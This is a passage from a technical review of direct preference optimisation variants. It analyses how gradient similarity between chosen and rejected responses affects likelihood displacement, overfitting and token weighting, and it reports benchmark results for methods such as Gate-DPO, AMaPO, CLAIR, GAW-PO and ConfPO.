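| AdaDPO | e raised to the per-token margin, at most 2 | The margin grows |
| Gate-DPO | 1/g, where g is between 0 and 1 | The rejected response's tokens become unlikely |

**Balanced-DPO**, from Ma and colleagues, multiplies the chosen term in the DPO loss by λ and the rejected term by 1 − λ, where λ = log π_l / (log π_w + log π_l). The ratio in the table treats λ as a constant. It is 1.7 when the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected response has probability 0.02, but it would have to be 5 for the derivatives with respect to the two probabilities to be equal in size. If both responses have the same average log-probability per token, the ratio is |y_l|/|y_w|, as in SimPO.

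With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Balanced-DPO raised the safety rate from 68.2% to 86.2% on the SafeRLHF dataset and from 78.3% to 81.9% on Anthropic's HH dataset. Rebalancing may not be the cause of these gains. When the two responses are equally likely, λ is one half and the loss becomes DPO with half the β. Running DPO with this smaller β would show how much of the gain comes from reducing β.

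The theory behind the method also assumes that the gradients of different responses' scores have equal length and are nearly perpendicular, so it leaves out most of what makes two responses' scores rise or fall together.

**AdaDPO** multiplies β for the chosen response by a factor of e^m, where m is the margin. This factor is the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's, π_w/π_l, divided by the same ratio under the reference model. At a margin of 10 it would be about 22,000, so the version Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues tested averages log-probabilities over tokens and caps the factor at 2.

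A ratio of 2 suits only some pairs. It falls just inside the band for the worked example with gradient norms of 3 and 5, but it would raise the probability of both responses if the norms were equal.

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AdaDPO and with DPO, using 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of the 16. Its best result was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. That gap is about the size of the benchmark's standard error, so the consistency across settings is more convincing than the best score. The two methods did not differ meaningfully on MT-Bench or on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions.

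**Gate-DPO**, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, targets squeezing directly. It multiplies the rejected term by

g = σ(50(q − 0.10)),

where q is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. At q = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and training is practically ordinary DPO. At 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08, which makes the ratio of the weights about 13. That is far above the band for most pairs with similar gradients, so both responses would tend to rise. But as the rejected response recovers, q increases and the gate opens again. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean, with a lower threshold.

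The table shows changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's HH data.

| Method | Margin | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO ends with a much smaller margin than DPO, so part of its improvement could come from separating the chosen and rejected responses less. The comparison with IPO is more informative because both methods have a margin of 8.5. Gate-DPO still leaves the chosen response slightly more likely, and it does far less damage to unrelated responses than IPO.

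Gating raised the chosen log-probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The need for it varied widely. Under plain DPO, the chosen log-probability fell by 11.9 in Pythia-410M but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B on the same data, so plain DPO does not always cause a large fall.

There is less evidence that the gate improves answers. Gated versions of DPO and three other losses had win rates between 52% and 69% against their ungated counterparts, but each win rate was based on only 30 prompts.

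## What high and low similarity imply for learning and overfitting

Researchers use the word "overfitting" for three different problems in preference optimisation:

- Runaway margins: the loss keeps pushing apart training pairs that the model already ranks correctly.
- Over-optimisation: the margin grows while the model's answers get worse.
- Poor generalisation: the model learns features peculiar to the training pairs, and so ranks those pairs better than new ones.

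A training run can have runaway margins, over-optimisation or poor generalisation without the other two. Gradient similarity affects how fast a margin grows, so its link to runaway margins follows from the equations. Its links to over-optimisation and poor generalisation are much less certain.

### When the reference model stops mattering

The developers of IPO argued that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model has no effect when preferences are deterministic, meaning that one response always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins with probability p has a score log(p/(1 − p)) higher than its rival. The optimal DPO model therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of the losing response against the winning one by

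((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8 this factor is 0.25 for β = 1 and about one millionth for β = 0.1. At p = 1 it is zero for every β. The penalty cannot prevent this because it is finite. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between the two responses, a policy that gives all of it to the preferred response incurs a penalty of only 0.69β, while its gain in score is infinite.

*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes preferences as usually deterministic, which fits datasets with one label per pair. A separately trained reward model would still give finite scores on such data. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), removing that model takes away an important source of regularisation.

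*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) derives DPO's optimum without the Bradley–Terry assumption. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, DPO multiplies each response's reference probability by (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), up to a common factor, where π_w and π_l are the response's frequencies among chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1, a response twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024, relative to a response equally common in both. The probability of a response that occurs only as a rejected one goes to zero. This applies to nearly every long rejected response in most datasets, because nearly every long response occurs only once.

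*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that DPO in effect maximises log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, while IPO maximises p itself, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are two responses, the first always beats the second, and each competes against an opponent drawn evenly from the two. If a response's tie against itself counts as half a win, the first response wins 75% of the time and the second 25%. The optimal gap between their log-probabilities, relative to the reference model, is the difference in win rates, 0.5, divided by τ. This equals IPO's target margin, 1/(2τ), at which the gradient on the pair is zero.

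IPO's target fixes only the gap between two responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that neither DPO nor IPO handles the penalty properly, because the preference data does not cover all the responses the reference model can write. The log-probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall by 100 while the IPO margin is exactly on target, and the lost probability can go to responses that are not in any pair.

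### Similar pairs separate slowly

One DPO step increases a pair's margin by about C|g_w − g_l|². If both gradients have norm G, this becomes

Δm ≈ 2CG²(1 − ρ)

At the start of training, the margin of a pair with ρ = 0.1 therefore grows nine times as fast as that of a pair with ρ = 0.9. The DPO weight σ(−βm) shrinks as the margin grows, so it shrinks sooner for the dissimilar pair. The table shows how both pairs change during training with β = 0.1, assuming small steps, fixed gradients and no interference from other pairs. Training is measured in arbitrary units.

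| Amount of training | Margin, ρ = 0.1 | Weight, ρ = 0.1 | Margin, ρ = 0.9 | Weight, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.11 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 44.6 | 0.011 | 21.8 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 68.0 | 0.001 | 45.7 | 0.010 |

The dissimilar pair's margin grows faster until it leads by about 22, which is log(9)/β. After that, both margins grow indefinitely at the same slow rate, and the similar pair has about nine times the weight of the dissimilar pair. The similar pair's contribution to the update (its weight times the length of g_w − g_l) rises from a third of the dissimilar pair's to three times as much. Under these assumptions, similar pairs influence the model least early in a run and most late on.

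Sasaki and Sato found that a tenth of the pairs received 52% of the total weight after three passes, which fits this account. But small gradients, wrong labels and interference from other pairs would also concentrate the weight.

Under IPO, greater similarity slows a pair's approach to its target without changing the target. Of the two pairs, the similar one takes nine times as long.

The formula with 1 − ρ assumes that the two gradients have equal norms. Without that assumption, the margin grows in proportion to |g_w|²(1 + R² − 2ρR). At ρ = 0.9, the bracket is 0.2 for R = 1 and 1.4 for R = 2, so a pair whose rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one separates seven times as fast as a pair with equal norms. Both responses become less likely in the R = 2 case, with the chosen log-probability changing by −0.8 and the rejected one by −2.2, in units of C|g_w|².

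Measurements of the norm ratio disagree. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often larger. Wang and colleagues found that the chosen part of the gradient was larger throughout DPO training on Pythia-2.8B. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found both the logarithm of the norm ratio and the cosine close to zero. Equal norms are therefore a reasonable middle case. If most pairs also have a cosine near zero, though, gradient length explains more of the variation in learning speed than similarity does.

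### From learning speed to overfitting

These results support some conclusions about overfitting much better than others.

| Inference | Status |
|---|---|
| With equal norms, similar pairs separate more slowly and keep a high DPO weight for longer | Derived, for fixed gradients and no interference |
| DPO never stops pushing on either kind of pair | Derived, under the same assumptions |
| Wider margins can accompany worse answers | Measured, without gradient similarity |
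| A rejected response unlike any real answer loses probability quickly but improves the model little | Measured for gibberish, without gradient similarity |
| Models learn superficial features, such as length or style, from dissimilar pairs | Conjecture |
| Models memorise incidental wording or wrong labels from similar pairs | Conjecture |

Similarity alone does not determine generalisation. Let u be the gradient of a measure of performance on new prompts, such as the expected share of correct answers. To first order, a DPO step on one pair changes that measure by C u · (g_w − g_l). For given norms, ρ determines the length of g_w − g_l, but the benefit on new prompts also depends on its direction relative to u. For example, two pairs can both have ρ = 0.9 even if the responses in one pair differ in a logical step and those in the other differ only in a greeting.

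The last two rows of the table are plausible for opposite reasons. The responses in a dissimilar pair differ in many ways, so the model can widen the margin by learning whichever difference is easiest, such as the preferred response being longer. When the responses are similar, most of what the model can learn from them may be an incidental choice of words. A similar pair also keeps its high weight for longer, which gives the model more time to learn that choice.

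Label noise could make this worse. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model uncertain raters by making the chance of a correct label depend on the difference in quality between the two responses. At their standard level of uncertainty, the label is correct 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. If pairs with similar gradients are also close in quality, DPO keeps its highest weights on the least reliable labels. But responses with similar gradients can still differ in quality, since a proof with one wrong sign can be almost identical to a correct one.

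### Wider margins and worse answers

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gave early evidence of over-optimisation at scale. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each loss. The data were 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and a private set of more than 100,000 pairs. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

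The best checkpoints were in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected ones. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided with falling win probabilities, especially after 1,000 steps.

With 32 pairs per batch, one pass through UltraFeedback takes about 1,960 steps, and no run lasted longer than one pass. The decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so it cannot come from memorising pairs through repetition. The decline under IPO suggests that a target margin alone does not prevent over-optimisation, at least at some values of τ.

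Shi and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They tracked the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the probability is evenly spread among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first, as the chosen responses lost some probability, and later fell. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. The squeezing effect also predicts a late concentration on a few tokens. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability fell and the outputs became more random.

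How far the chosen responses' likelihood should fall depends on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models that gave chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better. On open-ended prompts, somewhat lower likelihoods were associated with more varied text and higher win probabilities. These are correlations across checkpoints, and the win probabilities came from a reward model with its own biases. The results show that the margin between chosen and rejected likelihoods predicts quality poorly, but not whether the decline in the chosen responses' likelihood depends on how similar the paired responses are.

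### Effort spent on pairs the model has learned

DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, which may limit overfitting. Wang and colleagues divided the training data into thirds by DPO weight and measured how far each third moved Pythia-2.8B towards the answers it would eventually give. The third with the highest weights did not consistently contribute the most. They conclude that the weight is an unreliable measure of a pair's value and works mainly as a regulariser, by reducing the emphasis on pairs the model has already learned.

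The first half of that conclusion has direct support, but the second half is an interpretation because the test did not compare runs with and without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues came closer to such a comparison when they reported that an unweighted version could make the model degenerate. The derivation above also limits the claim, since the weight slows a margin's growth but does not stop it. If training on other pairs moves a mislabelled pair's margin below zero, against the wrong label, the weight rises above one half and strengthens the push towards that label.

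Wang and colleagues have better evidence on generalisation. When they tested the model on new questions, the chosen-response part of the update moved it towards its final answers early in training and away from them later. This reversal disappeared when they used questions from the training set instead. One would expect this if the model were learning features peculiar to the training data, though the test measures agreement with the final model, not the quality of its answers.

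In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) criticise the DPO weight for a different reason. They define overfitting as large gradients on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and underfitting as small gradients on pairs that it ranks incorrectly. DPO can produce both because its weight depends on the change since the reference model. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 20 higher than the rejected one, the model ranks the pair correctly from the start, but the initial weight is still one half. If the chosen response starts 20 lower and training improves the difference by 15, the weight falls to 0.18 at β = 0.1, although the chosen response is still 5 lower.

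AMaPO replaces SimPO's fixed target margin with a separate one for each pair. When the average score difference in a batch is positive, pairs above the average get a target of zero, and pairs below it get a target that grows exponentially with their distance from the average. Because the cut-off is the batch average, training still pushes strongly to widen the score difference of a pair that the model ranks correctly but less clearly than most others.

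The experiments measured ranking accuracy on pairs that resembled the training data and on pairs with both new prompts and new kinds of response. Across four starting models, AMaPO scored between 0.8 points below and 1.5 points above SimPO on the familiar pairs, and 0.6 to 7.0 points above it on the new ones. This suggests that AMaPO generalises better. AMaPO also scored 16 to 28 points above DPO on the new pairs, but that comparison is less fair because the measure ranks responses by raw probability, whereas DPO trains the change in probability from a reference model.

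RM-Bench tests whether models rank responses by substance or by style. After DPO, Mistral 7B ranked 89.8% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 18.7% when it had the worse style. With AMaPO, the figures were 86.4% and 25.4%. Both models evidently relied on style. Training on dissimilar pairs might encourage reliance on superficial features like this, but the bias could also have existed before preference training.

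One ablation tests the idea of wasted effort more directly by removing the zero target for pairs above the average. On Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, this lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.3% to 22.3%. On the instruction-tuned version, it lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.2 to 6.7 but raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, so further training on learned pairs was not simply wasted.

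### Contrast and the quality of the chosen response

Developers often look for pairs with a large difference in quality, assuming that a clear contrast helps the model learn. Pan and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to grade several responses to each prompt. On UltraFeedback, when they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, it rose from 25.8% to 36.5%.

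They then built datasets that separate the two factors. When the reward gap was roughly constant, improving the chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points. The gap itself therefore had a small effect, and much of its apparent benefit came from the higher-quality chosen responses that usually accompany it.

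The gap in these experiments is a difference in reward scores, which may have little to do with the angle between gradients. The accompanying theory cannot connect the two. According to one of its theorems, DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response is not in the data. That is true only if every response has its own parameters, in which case responses could not affect each other through shared parameters.

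Another of their theorems shows that DPO with a small β approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses if the current model writes the rejected responses and the chosen ones stay fixed. This is because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8%. Since g_l averages to zero in this setting, its inner product with g_w does too, although it can be large for individual pairs. Similarity on UltraFeedback may therefore be usually positive partly because other models wrote its responses.

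### The case for minimally different pairs

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two responses should differ only in ways that matter. In its method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes a response and a stronger model revises it as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.

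They compared CLAIR with three other datasets on the same 32,000 prompts, using Llama 3 8B Instruct as the model and GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser and judge. The table shows the share of distinct tokens common to both responses and the largest gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each result comes from the June or August 2024 version of the benchmark.

| Pairs | Shared tokens | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
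|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Two responses from the model itself | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Responses from other models | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Model's own against a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The first and last rows give the strongest evidence for close pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, but only the revisions improved the model. The comparison with the model's own pairs supports them less, because those pairs shared almost as many tokens as CLAIR's and did better under DPO. The "minimal" revisions also differed from the originals by more than 1,100 single-character edits on average. Every figure is inflated because it is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the benchmark itself.

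APO-zero, the loss that worked best with CLAIR, has a separate term for each response:

L = −σ(βu_w) + σ(βu_l)

where u_w and u_l are the changes in log-probability since the reference model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present it as a loss that explicitly raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. Its two weights are equal at the start, as in DPO, so it does not guarantee this for every pair. But the weight on a response shrinks as its log-probability moves away from the starting value. If βu_w has fallen to −1 and βu_l to −3, the chosen gradient has 4.4 times the weight of the rejected one. The loss thus resists a joint fall, which DPO does not.

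This resistance matters because the cancellation that makes close pairs informative also makes them risky. Write the two gradients as g_w = s + a and g_l = s + b, where s comes from the content they share. As with a shared beginning, s cancels from the DPO step, which follows a − b. But the dot product s · (a − b) still contributes equally to the change in both log-probabilities. When s has a large norm, even slight alignment with the step can determine whether both log-probabilities rise or fall.

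For example, let s = (10, 0) and a = (0, 1). If b = (0, −1), the step is along (0, 2), which has no component along the shared content s, so the chosen response rises by 2 and the rejected one falls by 2. If b = (1, −1), the step is along (−1, 2). The margin then grows by 5 instead of 4, but the chosen response falls by 8 and the rejected one by 13. The gradient similarity is 0.98 in both cases.

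A close pair can therefore give a clean signal or cause likelihood displacement, depending on whether the difference between the gradients overlaps with what they share. This explains how CHES filtering, which removes pairs with similar representations, can help in one setting while CLAIR, which uses pairs with similar wording, helps in another. CLAIR's stronger June result with APO-zero fits this explanation, but the better August result under DPO shows that close pairs do not always need a special loss.

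### Accuracy on new problems

A search in late 2026 found no study that relates the measured gradient similarity of preference pairs to accuracy on held-out data. The closest theory and experiment use other measures of similarity.

Im and Li's theory covers DPO, IPO and the hinge loss when some labels are wrong. It assumes two groups of prompts with opposite preferences between the same two one-token answers. If the groups have well-separated hidden states and the dataset is large, the trained model makes almost no errors on new prompts until the share of wrong labels comes close to one half. The guarantee ends at a distance from one half proportional to ((2 + k)/k)√(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs and k measures how tightly each group clusters. Reducing k from 2 to 0.2 multiplies this distance by 5.5, and offsetting that takes more than 30 times as many pairs. The result concerns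 separation between groups of prompts, so it does not show whether the two responses within a pair should be similar.

The experiment in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems. It used correct GPT-4o solutions as the chosen responses and varied only the source of the incorrect, rejected ones. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 5,000 new problems.

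| Rejected responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (more supervised fine-tuning) | 60.9% |
| Gibberish of matching length | 60.9% |
| A 3B model's failures, moved to other prompts | 62.0% |
| A 3B model's failures on the same prompts | 62.6% |
| Failures of the original 14B model | 59.6% |
| Failures of the 14B model after supervised fine-tuning | 58.2% |

Training lowered the probability of rejected gibberish more than that of any real code, but accuracy barely changed, so fast separation between preferred and rejected responses is not a sign of useful learning. Using the model's own failures as rejected responses made it worse than training without any rejected responses. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* attributes this to near misses, which already have high probability under the model and offer little useful contrast with the correct solution.

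Across sources, accuracy was lower when the rejected responses were more likely under the reference model. The correlation was −0.97 for the 7B model, but over only five sources. A more controlled test used eight failed solutions per problem from the same source and selected among them by likelihood, after matching length and the share of tests passed. For all five sources, selecting less likely failures gave better results than selecting at random. For a 1.5B source, less likely failures led to 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for more likely ones.

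This seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, which makes unlikely rejected responses the dangerous ones. But for the 14B model, responses from even the least likely source had a typical per-token probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.92 for the most likely source, so responses from every source were fairly likely under the model on average.

Displacement could explain the harm from near misses, since lowering the probability of a likely, almost correct solution may also lower that of the correct one. The evidence for this is weak. None of the measurements of the rejected responses' gradient effects, the margins or the likelihood curves reflected the advantage of using smaller models' failures over the model's own.

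## Using gradient similarity to weight tokens and choose pairs

A rejected response that is nearly correct contains many tokens that a good answer also needs. The loss weights d_w and d_l scale all of a response's tokens together. They change how large the inner product can be before both log-probabilities move the same way, but not the inner product itself. Contrasting different tokens or different pairs does change it. If each rejected token's gradient g_l,t has its own weight w_t, the drag on the chosen response depends on

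Σ_t w_t (g_w · g_l,t)

instead of g_w · g_l. Lowering the weight of a token reduces the drag if its inner product with g_w is positive and increases it if the inner product is negative, so a good weighting has to take account of the sign.

### A learned token mask

Yuan and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that learns which tokens to contrast. Every token in both responses gets a learnable score, which depends on the prompt and the text before the token. A token counts towards the margin only if its score reaches a threshold, and the loss adds a penalty η for each token that counts:

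L = −log σ( sum over kept chosen tokens − sum over kept rejected tokens ) + η × (number of kept tokens)

Each sum adds the tokens' changes in log-probability relative to the reference model. A hard threshold gives the scores no useful gradient, so a steep logistic function would replace it in practice. The penalty follows LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Ideally, the mask would keep words such as "positive" and "negative" in the sentiment data and drop the identical words around them.

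Yuan and colleagues present this as a possible design and report no experiments with it. Judging by the formula, a test should check for two problems. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so every change in log-probability is zero and only the penalty affects the scores. A strong penalty could remove all the tokens before the model has learned which ones matter. Later, the mask can reduce the loss by dropping tokens in the chosen response that have become less likely. If the log-probabilities of a chosen response's three tokens have changed by +2, +1 and −4, the changes sum to −1, but dropping the third token raises the sum to +3. The margin then improves even though the chosen response has become less likely.

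### How GAW-PO weights rejected tokens

GAW-PO calculates its weights from gradients before training starts. It weights only the rejected tokens, and every chosen token keeps a weight of 1. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the chosen gradient for each pair, using the small adapter probe described earlier.
2. Average these gradients over the dataset to get a direction that chosen responses support in general.
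3. Take the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with its own pair's chosen gradient and with the dataset average. The larger of the two is the token's score, s_t.
4. Divide each score by the largest absolute score in the same response, and convert the result into a weight, w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|).
5. Run DPO with each rejected token's change in log-probability multiplied by its weight.

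Because the score is the larger of the two inner products, the method can lower a token's weight even when penalising that token would help the chosen response in its own pair. For example, a token with an inner product of −3 with its own chosen response and +1 with the dataset average gets a score of 1, which lowers its weight.

Suppose a rejected response has three tokens with scores of 4, 0 and −4:

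| Score | Score divided by 4 | Weight in GAW-PO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −4 | −1 | 0.73 | 1 |

If these scores were the exact inner products with g_w, they would sum to zero in DPO, and the push against the rejected response would leave the chosen log-probability unchanged. With the GAW-PO weights, the sum would be 0.27 × 4 − 0.73 × 4 = −1.85, and the same push would raise the chosen log-probability by 1.85, in units of C.

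Because the rescaled scores lie between −1 and 1, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore penalises every rejected token, but less than DPO does. One extreme score can also push the other weights towards 0.5. If the response had a fourth token with a score of −40, the first three weights would be 0.475, 0.5 and 0.525. Scores of 0.004, 0 and −0.004 would also give the same weights as 4, 0 and −4, even though penalising tokens with such small scores would barely affect the chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues suggest trying other ways of converting scores into weights, such as using each token's rank.

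Weighting only the rejected side also affects any beginning that both responses share. The gradients of these shared tokens cancel in DPO, but in GAW-PO a shared token with a rejected weight of 0.27 keeps 73% of its chosen gradient, so the update raises its probability. GAW-PO therefore acts partly like a likelihood term on the shared beginning.

### Results on OLMo 3 7B

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B for one pass on about 209,000 pairs. They took these from the data used for the official model's DPO stage, keeping only English, single-turn pairs of moderate length. They tested on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering, and averaged three runs. The table includes three other methods that weight tokens.

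| Method | Basis for token weights | Average | BBH (reasoning) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | None | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 31.47 |
| DPO | All equal | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 33.26 |
| AAO | Similar tokens in the other response | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 30.88 |
| TI-DPO | Gradient length at the input embedding, and position | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 31.55 |
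| TIS-DPO | Probability gap between two extra models | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 34.08 |
| GAW-PO | Signed gradient inner product | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO had the best score on eight of the 11 benchmarks. BBH and LiveCodeBench account for almost three quarters of its net lead over DPO. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 3.5 points below DPO and did worse than the model before preference training.

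The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because GAW-PO used a learning rate of 0.00001 and DPO used 0.000002. In a second experiment, both methods used the higher rate, and β varied from 0.2 down to 0.002. The two methods performed similarly at the larger values of β. DPO did best at a β of about 0.02, then got worse as β fell, and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and averaged 47.82 at 0.002, which was better than DPO at any setting.

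With a smaller β, the DPO gradient fades at a larger margin, about 2,500 at β = 0.002 compared with about 50 at β = 0.1. DPO can reach a margin that large while both responses become much less likely. GAW-PO discourages this, as DPO-Shift does, because the rejected side counts for only about half as much.

Dutulescu and colleagues ran two controls at β = 0.002 to separate the effect of this general reduction from the effect of the choice of tokens. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average weight in GAW-PO. The other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1.

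| Rejected weights | Average | HumanEval+ (programming) | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 | 76.63 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 | 76.71 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 | 76.61 |

Uniform weights, which use no information about individual tokens, produced about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model. They turn the loss into DPO-Shift with f = 0.489. Setting f to 0.5 did worse than DPO in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so such a strong reduction may help only when β is very small.

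Gradient-based weights added another 2.1 points to the average, but more than half of this gain came from HumanEval+, where scores also varied widely between versions of GAW-PO. Dutulescu and colleagues tried grouping the chosen gradients into clusters and comparing each rejected token with every cluster's average instead of one dataset average. With two clusters, the HumanEval+ score fell to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights, but with four it was 75.6. The large gap on HumanEval+ may therefore reflect a specific coding failure that some settings happen to avoid. Overall, four clusters scored 47.94 and eight scored 47.89, so the extra directions helped very little.

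The random control is also not quite a fair comparison, because its weights vary more than GAW-PO's. A fairer control would shuffle GAW-PO's weights among the tokens of each response, which would keep their spread and remove only their connection to the gradients.

In the examples that Dutulescu and colleagues publish, a token's weight depends on its context. In a rejected answer about the chemistry of oxides, the token "acid" gets a low weight where the description is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. But Dutulescu and colleagues do not report how the log-probabilities of chosen responses changed during training, so it is unclear from the benchmark scores alone whether GAW-PO reduces likelihood displacement or helps in some other way.

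### Matching tokens by their embeddings

AAO (ambiguity awareness optimisation) addresses the same problem as GAW-PO without computing token gradients. It compares the input embeddings of the tokens in the two responses and gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response.

Input embeddings do not depend on context. Suppose the chosen response is "The drug is safe, not dangerous" and the rejected one is "The drug is dangerous, not safe". Both responses contain the same words, so AAO reduces the weight of all of them, including "safe" and "dangerous", whose order determines the meaning. A gradient score can distinguish these two words from the rest. They are alternatives for the position after "The drug is", and if the model assigns both a high probability there, their gradients tend to have a negative inner product.

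AAO scored slightly below DPO in the OLMo test. This is weak evidence against AAO, because Dutulescu and colleagues used fixed thresholds, whereas the original version trains a small network to set them.

### Keeping the tokens the model finds unlikely

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens by the model's confidence. It changes SimPO so that a token counts only if its probability is no higher than the average for its response. The loss then averages log-probabilities over the remaining tokens. The selection is recalculated during training from probabilities SimPO already computes, so it adds no computational overhead. The method kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% at the end.

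Confidence is used because it predicts the length of a token's gradient. Yoon and colleagues measured token gradients in Llama 3 8B and found that a few were much longer than the rest, and that unlikely tokens tended to have the longest gradients. When they trained with SimPO on only the high-confidence tokens, the model learned to separate the training pairs but its answers did not improve.

ConfPO beat SimPO on all four models tested. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.3 to 2.1 points and the win rate on Arena-Hard by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Applying the same token selection to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 points for Mistral 7B and 4.0 for Llama 3 8B. Keeping the same share of tokens at random scored 3.8 and 3.0 points lower than SimPO with all tokens on those two models, so the choice of tokens matters. Some of ConfPO's gain over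 SimPO may come from tuning, because ConfPO used its own settings, generally a lower β and a higher γ.

A token's confidence indicates the length of its gradient but not its direction. ConfPO treats two rejected tokens with a probability of 0.1 identically, even if one has a score of 4 and the other −4. The tokens it drops have short gradients and contribute little to the inner product of the two responses' gradients, so most of the inner product, whether positive or negative, comes from the tokens it keeps. ConfPO can therefore focus training on more informative tokens without making the two responses less entangled.

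The selection can also disturb the cancellation in a shared beginning, because each response has its own threshold. Suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.6, and the average token probability is 0.7 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one. ConfPO then keeps the token in the chosen response and drops it from the rejected one, so the update raises its probability. If the averages were swapped, the update would lower it.

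### Restoring under-confident chosen tokens

TAB-PO leaves the penalty on rejected tokens unchanged and supports chosen tokens that need it. Fodeh and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + λ × (average of −log p over chosen tokens with p < τ)

Here p is the model's current probability for a chosen token, τ is a confidence threshold and λ sets the strength of the term. If p is below τ for n tokens, each of them gets an extra weight of λ/n. For example, with β = 0.1, a margin of zero and λ = 1, the DPO weight is 0.05. The extra weight is also 0.05 if 20 tokens are below the threshold. If only one token is below it, the extra weight is 1, so the total weight on that token is 21 times what it is in DPO.

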